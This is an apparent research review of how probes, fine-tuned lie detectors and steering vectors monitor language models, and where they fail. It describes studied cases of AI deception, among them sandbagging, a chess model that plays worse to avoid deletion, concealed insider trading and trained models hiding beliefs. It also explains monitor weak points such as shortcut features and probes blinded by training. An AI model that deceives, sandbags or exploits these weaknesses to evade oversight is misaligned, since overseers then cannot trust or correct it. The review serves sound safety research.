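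These figures assume that the threshold still gives a 1 per cent false positive rate on new conversations. For one of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that simpler probes can be better at keeping scores comparable across datasets. It trained probes on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, leaving out each dataset in turn. A small neural network had an average AUROC of 0.844 within the test datasets but only 0.747 when their scores were pooled, evidently because its scores were too high on some datasets and too low on others. A linear probe that averaged over tokens reached 0.845 on the pooled scores.

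The attention probe had the best average score within datasets, 0.918, compared with 0.998 on data from the training sources. But the probes' ranking changed from one dataset to another, so its extra capacity did not reliably help.

### From short inputs to very long ones

The averaging probe did much worse when Google DeepMind built monitors for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens, in which the request was a tiny part of a large body of code.

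A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 200 tokens that score +5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is +0.2, so a probe with a threshold of zero flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, and the probe misses it. Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, but among a million harmless tokens a few will score high by chance.

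The table shows both problems as percentages. The overall error in the last column covers nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
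| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Highest-token probe with 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 38.1 |
| Attention probe over short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The fifth monitor in the table computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so a short request can still trigger it but one stray token usually cannot. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve programs, found another design that worked about equally well. Training an attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

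Capacity alone explains little of this. The ordinary attention probe has far more parameters than a linear probe because it passes each activation through a small neural network. It still missed 88 per cent of the long attacks. Changing how the linear probe combined its scores reduced its misses from 99 per cent to 2 per cent, but caused many false alarms. The designs that kept both misses and false alarms low had the small neural network as well as a better way of combining scores.

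Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting values. The run that did best on validation data had an overall error 0.8 percentage points lower, on average, than a typical run. Changing the design made a bigger difference, with the error of a typical run ranging from 6.4 per cent for the averaging linear probe to 2.5 per cent for the best design. Often another run would have done much better on the test data, but it could not be identified from the validation data. Difference-in-means has no starting values, so it gives the same vector every time.

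A better design alone did not make probes generalise broadly, and Kramár and colleagues recommend combining it with varied training data. Their data included conversations with several turns and harmless questions about computer security that resemble attacks. No monitor was best on every test. Deliberate attempts to defeat probes remain an unsolved problem.

Training the monitored model further can also change its activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used probes during training to discourage unwanted behaviour, then checked whether the probes still worked. The original probe remained largely reliable if gradient descent could not act directly on its score. When gradient descent could do so, the original probe often became much less accurate, but a linear probe refitted to the changed model could detect the behaviour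 again in most cases. An overseer should therefore retest a probe after every update to the model.

### Retraining one layer or a whole model

An overseer can also copy the monitored model's last layer and retrain only the copy as a classifier. The copy uses everything the earlier layers have computed, and the model that talks to users stays the same. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared this option with linear probes and with separate classifiers of four sizes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained all of them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The test prompts included kinds of disguise absent from the training data. They scored each method with a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

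| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.1% | below a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | about 4% | similar to a separate model costing 25% |

The costs of the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

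Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. All these versions performed slightly worse than a fully retrained copy of the main model, so restricting the training saved much computation but did not improve detection. One result does favour restriction, because the partly retrained models did as well on the test prompts as fully trained classifiers that had much lower losses on data from the training source. A developer who compared them only on data from that source would have underrated the partly retrained models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model's features generalise better.

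A later linear probe from Anthropic came closer to matching separate models on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fitted a single probe to the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They set each monitor to flag 0.1 per cent of a set of ordinary conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain dangerous information. The probe let through fewer harmful replies than a small separate classifier and almost as few as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

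With plenty of training data, reading fewer layers made the probe worse. For a model with 46 layers and d = 4,096, a probe that reads all of them has about 188,000 weights, 46 times as many as a probe on one layer. Using more than about a quarter of the available examples did not improve the probe, so variance probably caused little of its remaining error.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

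A cascade runs a cheap monitor on every conversation and an expensive one only on those the cheap monitor finds suspicious or uncertain. If the cheap monitor costs c₁ per conversation, the expensive one costs c₂, and a fraction f goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

With a probe as the first stage, c₁ is almost zero. A false alarm at this stage wastes only some computation, so the probe's threshold can be low.

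A cascade can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a probe passes on 5 per cent of harmless conversations and 80 per cent of high-stakes ones to a language model, which then flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations it receives and 55 per cent of the high-stakes ones. In the earlier million conversations, the cascade would catch 440 high-stakes cases and raise about 500 false alarms. Nearly half its alarms would be real, compared with one in 19 for the language model alone, but it would miss 110 more cases. This assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent. If they tend to err on the same conversations, the gain will be smaller.

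Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also worked better than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers, although the second pair took more compute to run. Activations thus seem to provide information that a separate model reading the text does not fully use.

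Anthropic ran such a cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe sent 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges. It used about one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that checked every exchange with a single large classifier, partly because the new classifier itself needed less computation.

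Two other studies found gains from combining monitors. Kramár and colleagues used a probe and sent 8 per cent of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. McKenzie and colleagues sent conversations with middling probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. This improved on both monitors except when the language model was Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest tested. The combination then came close to Llama's accuracy and used much less computation.

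### Do probes learn only trigger words?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for harmful requests mostly detect surface features. They trained linear classifiers on the last-layer activations of several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one set of harmless instructions and one set of harmful requests. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new examples from the same sets, but they caught between 0 and 43 per cent of the harmful requests in two other collections.

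A badly placed threshold cannot be the only reason, because in one case the probe flagged none of the harmful requests in a new collection but 10 per cent of the harmless instructions in another.

Wang and colleagues then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases (n-grams), on the same text. Its accuracy on data from the training sources was between 84 and 100 per cent, and usually above 95. This shows that these frequencies were enough to separate the two sets, but not that the probes relied on them, because two methods can score nearly 100 per cent on an easy test for different reasons.

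In a more direct test of the probes, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The dangerous words were already gone before the rephrasing, so the probes must have relied on typical ways of phrasing a request. A second experiment used harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and the probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of them. The words themselves probably caused these errors.

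More capacity did not solve the problem. On one model, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network all had 99 per cent accuracy on familiar data but only 23 to 30 per cent on the cleaned requests. Yet three of the language models were right at least 96 per cent of the time when asked directly whether a request was harmful. These models could recognise harm, but the probes did not find the features that carry this information.

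The training data explain much of the failure. They paired one style of harmless instruction with one style of harmful request, so phrasing and harm went together in almost every example. Neither taking the difference between averages nor fitting a more flexible probe could have separated the two. McKenzie and colleagues trained on conversations with many tones, lengths and languages, and their probes transferred far better.

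Even those probes made some mistakes of this kind. One flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency". As with reply length, the overseer could remedy this by adding honest replies full of praise and sycophantic replies without any.

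## Why do lie detectors fail on kinds of lie they were not trained on?

Lie detectors fail on new kinds of lie mainly because the lies in their training data share features that other lies lack, such as an instruction to deceive. Limiting a detector's capacity does not remove these features, and both linear probes and fine-tuned language models have failed in much the same way. Lies are also harder to detect than dangerous requests because it is often unclear whether a model's false statement is a lie, and because models may have no single internal feature that all lies share.

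### From near-perfect scores to chance

The most encouraging result came from very simple training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. For one probe, they instructed the model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, and used the same beginning of a factual statement as the reply in both cases. The probe could therefore learn only from the instruction's effect on the activations. Another probe learned from replies to short role-playing scenarios.

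The tests were more realistic. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this not good enough to be a robust defence.

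The catch rates are sensitive to how the threshold is set. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper that repeated the work, reports that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of each reply's average score. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive role-playing replies caught from 96 per cent to 73 per cent but left AUROC unchanged.

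In smaller models, probes cannot even reliably rank unfamiliar kinds of lie above honest replies. Probes on five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fitted to one of three datasets (role-playing, insider trading or sandbagging), had an average AUROC of about 0.9 on new examples from the same dataset and 0.47 on the other two. Probes fitted to role-playing scored only 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked the honest reply as more deceptive. Format may be part of the reason, because the role-playing replies were free text and the sandbagging replies were multiple-choice answers. The replies were also written by Llama-3.3-70B, not by the small models being probed.

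To expose these failures, a test has to leave a whole kind of lie out of the detector's training data. Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and lying replies from several models, allows this because it sorts the lies by type. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses it this way to check whether a probe detects lying in general or only the type it was trained on.

### Fine-tuned detectors

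A linear probe may have too little capacity to represent lying. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried a much larger kind of detector. The researchers induced models to lie in 12 settings. In one, a model playing a family's press representative denied a relative's criminal conviction. In another, a chess model that faced deletion for playing too well chose a worse move. In a third, a model picked a wrong answer because it had a star next to it, then gave a plausible reason that did not mention the star.

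They then trained rank-16 LoRAs on Gemma 3 models to answer whether a reply was a lie, using about 5,000 examples per fold (a group of related settings). Each detector was trained on half the kinds of lie. Training raised its AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other half it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without this training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not improve transfer.

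Larger models often did better with a prompt alone. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 at detecting its own lies, though some settings were easy because the conversation included the instruction to lie.

When the LoRA detectors worked on a new kind of lie, it resembled the kind they were trained on. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't handle ASCII text also worked on chess sandbagging, where the model again pretended to be less able than it was. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie rarely detected sandbagging.

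Hopkins and colleagues used only one LoRA rank and did not train a linear probe on the same examples. Their study therefore cannot show that the LoRAs had enough capacity to learn the superficial features of each setting, or that a smaller detector would have been safer.

### Does a simpler probe transfer better?

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made the missing comparison for probes. They trained probes of different flexibility on the same labelled replies, using activations from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, and tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench:

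- In the convincing game, the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself.
- In gender secret, a model trained to know the user's gender denies knowing it.
- In harmful choice, the model gives a wrong multiple-choice answer to a user with harmful aims.
- In harmful denial, the model tells such a user that it doesn't know the answer.

The table gives AUROC averaged over two layers, with the least flexible probe first.

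| Probe | Convincing game | Gender secret | Harmful choice | Harmful denial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Two chosen dimensions | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Trained on the same kind of lie | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

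Capacity made little difference. The simplest and most flexible probes were about equally bad, and on average none of the four did better than guessing. The quadratic probe did worse than logistic regression on the convincing game, as expected from the variance argument, but difference-in-means did even worse.

The last row uses activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the model was being deceptive. A logistic regression on that question averaged an AUROC of only 0.41 when its training data came from elsewhere. Changing the training data, while keeping the input and type of probe the same, raised AUROC to 0.93.

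One comparison by Cooney and colleagues favours a simpler detector. The detector is a logistic regression on 50 numbers, each measuring how far the model leans towards "yes" on a yes-or-no question unrelated to its reply. Replacing the numbers with the activations behind them, and the regression with a small neural network, reduced median balanced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.76. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. High variance from the added capacity may explain the drop, but so may the change in inputs.

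### Probes that detect disobedience

A model trained to be honest usually breaks a rule when it lies, so a probe may learn to detect rule-breaking instead of lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a false answer that followed an instruction and a true answer that broke it. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, 13, was in round brackets, and the false answer, 11, was in square brackets. A probe that tracks truth should favor 13, while one that tracks rule-following should favor 11.

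The researchers also had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. To stop a probe from relying on the instruction to play a character, they placed both a true answer and a false answer after the same instruction. The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for several earlier probes and a new one. All the probes are linear, so they differ much more in training data than in capacity.

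| Training data | Role-play | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" and one "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| About 130,000 replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.90 | 0.03 |
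| New probe: true and false statements, including some after orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on the largest dataset followed compliance most closely. More examples of the same kind only reinforce the wrong association, just as more data of the same kind doesn't help a regression when a predictor's weight later changes sign. The new probe did well because its training data included some true answers that disobeyed an order and some false answers that obeyed one.

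The new probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to break that link. The role-play result is better evidence, and the probe never fell below 0.90 on two Gemma models either. But unknown shortcuts probably remain, because the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's tests for shortcuts and still scored 0.17 on role-play.

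### Which part of the training data matters?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions (one honest, one deceptive), the layer, the set of facts and the selection of tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer, 2.5 per cent for the set of facts and 0.6 per cent for the selection of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent.

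Collecting facts from more subjects is therefore a poor way to add variety. The wording that tells the model how to deceive matters much more. Every probe was a logistic regression on a single layer, so these percentages cannot be compared with the effect of capacity.

Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Across ten test datasets, the standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but they picked using the test scores, so that figure is probably too high.

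Two checks suggest that part of the gain is real. A probe chosen on one half of a dataset ranked first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent by chance. On artificial datasets, each made for one kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, though it was among the three best probes in only eight.

Specialization can correct some false alarms. In one example, a model acting as Boeing's spokesperson truthfully answered a question about faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because a spokesperson would be expected to protect the company. A probe trained with instructions to tell overt lies did not flag it.

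Varying the training instructions does not guarantee better detection. When Cooney and colleagues trained on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy over 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Some models improved by about 8 points, while others lost more than that. Specialized probes also fall well short of probes trained on the test datasets' own lies, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

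### Choosing a few components

If a probe finds a shortcut because it can search thousands of dimensions, confining it to fewer should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on role-playing data, trained probes on various subsets of these components, and tested the probes on insider trading and sandbagging.

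| Dimensions the probe could use | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The probes in the last row still learned their weights from role-playing alone, but their components were chosen using labels from the new data. An overseer without such labels could not use this method, so the result only shows what a good choice of components could achieve.

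For the middle row, a language model read the role-playing examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely that contrast was to hold elsewhere. This method needed no new labels. For insider trading, it closed 78 per cent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best choice, but for sandbagging it closed only 25 per cent.

The benefit came from knowing which components to keep, as with Dawes's experts, and not simply from using fewer dimensions. Keeping the same number of components but choosing those with the highest variance did far worse on both tests, and choosing those the ordinary probe relied on most did no better than using all of them.

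*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) seems to be evidence against the simplest probes. On Gemma 3 models, a single dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and probes needed at least five dimensions to recover the signal. Ordinary probes had an AUROC of 0.998 or more on clean data, but their performance fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles restored AUROC to about 0.98 on styles left out of training.

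The two findings on dimensions are compatible. The best subsets in Yoo and Skapars's tests had 8 to 15 components, so a handful of dimensions can work better than thousands even though one is too few. The studies differ more in their remedies. Training on varied styles teaches a probe to ignore style but doesn't show it new kinds of lie, so a probe that still works when the prose changes from formal to casual may miss sandbagging. Choosing components is an attempt to handle the harder change, to a new kind of lie, without examples of it.

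### General and specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some directions in a model separate truth from falsehood in many domains, some in a few, and some in only one. Poor transfer therefore need not mean that a model represents each kind of lie separately. Probes trained on five kinds of true and false statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well between those kinds, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. One was sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its own answer to a science question to agree with the user. In the other, the model is told to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction.

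A probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it.

As in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, the covariance-weighted similarity between two probes predicts how well one will do on the other's data. For probes w_A and w_B, with Σ the covariance matrix of the test data, it is

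similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

In the idealised normal case, the best direction for domain B is w_B = Σ⁻¹δ, so w_A·δ = w_AᵀΣw_B and the earlier formula for AUROC becomes

AUROC(A on B) = Φ(similarity × Φ⁻¹(AUROC(B on B)))

If B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.98, a probe whose similarity to it is 0.5 scores 0.85 on B. A probe with a similarity of 0 scores 0.5, and one with a similarity of −0.3 scores 0.27. AUROC rises almost linearly with similarity unless the similarity is high. In Ying and colleagues' data, where Σ also includes the difference between the groups, a straight line explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC.

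The ordinary cosine, which leaves out Σ, explained 56 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 entries, but in these data they vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ in all the other directions and still give the same scores. Probes that are at right angles by the ordinary cosine, like those in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, may therefore be more alike than they seem.

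A lie detector that works on every training domain may not work on a new one, as an invented example shows. In this example, activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, with no correlations. Each kind of lie shifts them by 1 along a direction common to all lies and by 3 along a direction of its own. Difference-in-means probes would then have these AUROCs.

| Probe | Factual lies | Sycophantic lies | A kind not in training |
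|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on factual lies | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Trained on factual and sycophantic lies | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| The common direction alone | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The probe trained on two kinds of lie mostly adds up two specific directions, although it looks general. If it were trained on nine kinds, it would score 0.84 on those kinds and 0.69 on a new one, so training on more kinds helps, but slowly. Adding up specific directions would also produce a gap like the one Hopkins and colleagues found. Limiting the number of parameters, however tightly, would not close that gap, because the specific directions are simpler to find than the one common to all kinds of lie.

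Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones. Their steering experiment is consistent with this. Most specific directions slightly strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly weakened it.

A probe trained on several other kinds of truth is a poor substitute for one trained on examples of sycophancy. Such probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in Llama-3.3-70B's base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant, but only 0.62 in the chat model.

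### Lies that training has instilled

When a model is instructed to lie, the instruction leaves traces in its activations. A model that lies because of a hidden aim might not produce those traces. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested detectors both on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to conceal something. One trained model, for example, assumed its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives medians for three detectors.

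| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's written reasoning as well as its reply and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

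Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on replies from the models trained to lie, so much of their loss of accuracy comes from a threshold set on ordinary conversations. Cooney and colleagues refitted the detectors to every trained model, so the detectors were not out of date. They used prompted lies to choose among difference-in-means, logistic regression and a small neural network, so their choice did not take into account which method would work best on trained lies.

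They also prompted a model to keep the same secret about gender without training it to do so, to test whether the probes failed because of the kind of lie or because of how it arose. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues was still at chance, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the lie comes from training or prompting. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training had changed what the probe relied on.

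### When is a false statement a lie?

A lie is usually a statement the speaker believes is false, so labelling one requires evidence of what the model believes. Hopkins and colleagues asked the model each question neutrally and then under pressure, and looked for contradictions between the answers. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information and changed about 25 per cent of the labels. For self-sycophancy, where a model favours text presented as its own, 46 per cent of the labels were unstable.

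The remaining labels can be wrong in less obvious ways. A model that chose a wrong answer because a star marked it may have no access to the reason for its choice, in which case its explanation is mistaken but not a lie. An unsure model may change its answer automatically when a user disagrees. A model playing a press representative may internally represent the company's version as true during the role-play.

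It is also unclear whether models trained to lie are really lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of trained models. They also used a model without safety refusals to check the labels on Llama-3.3-70B's harmful-choice replies in Liars' Bench. Its results differed from 34 per cent of the "lie" labels and 13 per cent of the "honest" ones.

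Simple arithmetic shows how much damage random errors of this size can do. If a share a of the "lies" and a share b of the "honest" replies have the wrong label, regardless of the detector's scores, then

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − ½)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.13, a perfect detector would appear to score 0.77. Harmful choice is also the setting where Moustafa and colleagues' probes scored lowest when trained and tested on the same kind of lie, at 0.75 and 0.82 on the two layers. Their replies came from a different model, so the match is only suggestive.

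Random labelling errors pull scores towards 0.5 but not past it, unless more than half the labels are wrong, so they cannot explain logistic regression's score of 0.14 on harmful denial. Narrow training data are a better explanation, because a ranking reverses only if some feature accompanies lying in the training data and honesty in the test data. Random errors also cannot be common where a detector scores 0.95 on the kinds of lie it was trained on, because a + b would have to be 0.1 or less.

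Systematic labelling errors are harder to notice than random ones. If the labels count every change of role as a lie, a detector can score very well by recognising changes of role, but it will then miss lies that don't involve a change of role. In this case, doubtful labels and narrow data are the same problem, and neither a smaller probe nor a larger LoRA can correct it.

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by using a definition of lying they can check. Whatever role the model is playing, they count its statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to deceive. This definition ignores intent, but a user receives the same false information either way. An overseer could treat sycophancy similarly, by asking the model for its opinion of an essay without revealing who wrote it, then labelling praise as sycophantic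 only if it contradicts that opinion.

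## How reliably does a steering vector work on new inputs?

A steering vector usually moves a model's behaviour in the intended direction on average, but on many individual inputs it does little or makes the unwanted behaviour more likely. Adding more examples of the same kind rarely fixes this, because the vector barely changes after the first hundred or so. Its main weakness is that it makes the same change to every input, when different inputs may need different changes.

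### How researchers measure steering

Many tests use multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not. A language model gives each possible next token a score, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The model's propensity towards the behaviour on input x at steering strength α is

m(x, α) = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

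If only those two answers are possible, the probability of the behaviour is σ(m). Researchers compute m at several steering strengths and fit a straight line to the results, either for one input or for the average over many. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) calls the slope of this line steerability. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

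A vector can have a positive average steerability even if it has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Suppose an overseer wants a model to be more honest and tries two vectors on ten questions. Without steering, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each question honestly. Vector A has a steerability of 0.8 on every question. Vector B has a steerability of 2 on six questions and −1 on the other four, so its average is also 0.8. The table shows the percentage chance of an honest answer.

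| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A, all ten questions | 50 | 69 | 83 |
| Vector B, six questions | 50 | 88 | 98 |
| Vector B, four questions | 50 | 27 | 12 |
| Vector B, average | 50 | 64 | 64 |

Doubling the strength of vector B makes honest answers almost certain on six questions and unlikely on four, while the average stays at 64 per cent. The overseer would have to look at individual questions to notice this.

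For free text, another language model usually rates how strongly each reply shows the behaviour. Such tests also need a control vector. In *CogBias* (2026), any sufficiently large steering vector reduced a model's cognitive biases, even one at right angles to the learned direction. The learned directions reduced bias by only 1.6 per cent more than the controls, so the reduction was weak evidence that the learned directions represented bias.

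### The first systematic test

Tan and colleagues tested difference-in-means vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets. The datasets covered topics such as political and religious views, personality traits, sycophancy, desire for power and willingness to accept correction. Most had 1,000 questions written by a language model, 40 per cent of which were used to compute the vector.

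The steering vector's effect varied widely between questions in every dataset, even though the test questions came from the same source as the training questions. On several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Each label (A or B, or Yes or No in some datasets) marked the behaviour equally often in the training data, so the vector should not have favoured either. Yet steering worked better on one dataset about accepting correction when the matching answer was B, and on one about self-awareness when it was A. Balancing the data cannot remove this bias because the data were already balanced. Correcting for a model's general preference for A does not help either, because that preference changes m by the same amount at every strength and so does not affect the slope. On many datasets,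 most of the variation remained unexplained.

Tan and colleagues then computed each vector under a neutral system prompt and applied it to prompts with an added instruction, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans," that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with a rank correlation between the two settings of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Average steerability was lower than before, particularly for Qwen.

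Vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This is a drawback for an overseer, who most needs steering where the model does not already behave well. Steering also tended to work well on the same datasets in both models, with a correlation of 0.77, so success seems to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model.

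### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets from the same collection. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test inputs, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

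The steering vector v is the average of the differences within the training pairs. Braun measured how closely the individual differences align with v by averaging their cosine similarity to it. Vectors worked better, and steered backwards less often, when the differences pointed in similar directions.

Separation between the positive and negative activations along v also predicted success. Braun measured it with the discriminability index,

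d′ = (difference between the two group means along v) / (standard deviation within the groups)

In the idealised normal case, a probe that uses v has an AUROC of Φ(d′/√2). A difference-in-means direction that detects a behaviour well is therefore more likely to steer it well. Braun points out that this is a correlation, and that good detection and good steering may both result from the model representing the behaviour along a single direction.

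*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such relationship across 50 behaviours. The size of the gap between positive and negative examples correlated at −0.05 with how strongly steered replies showed the behaviour. The two results may be compatible, because d′ divides the gap by the spread within each group and cosine similarity ignores the size of the gap. Another difference is that Bas and Novak steered free text, where a vector can fail by making the reply incoherent.

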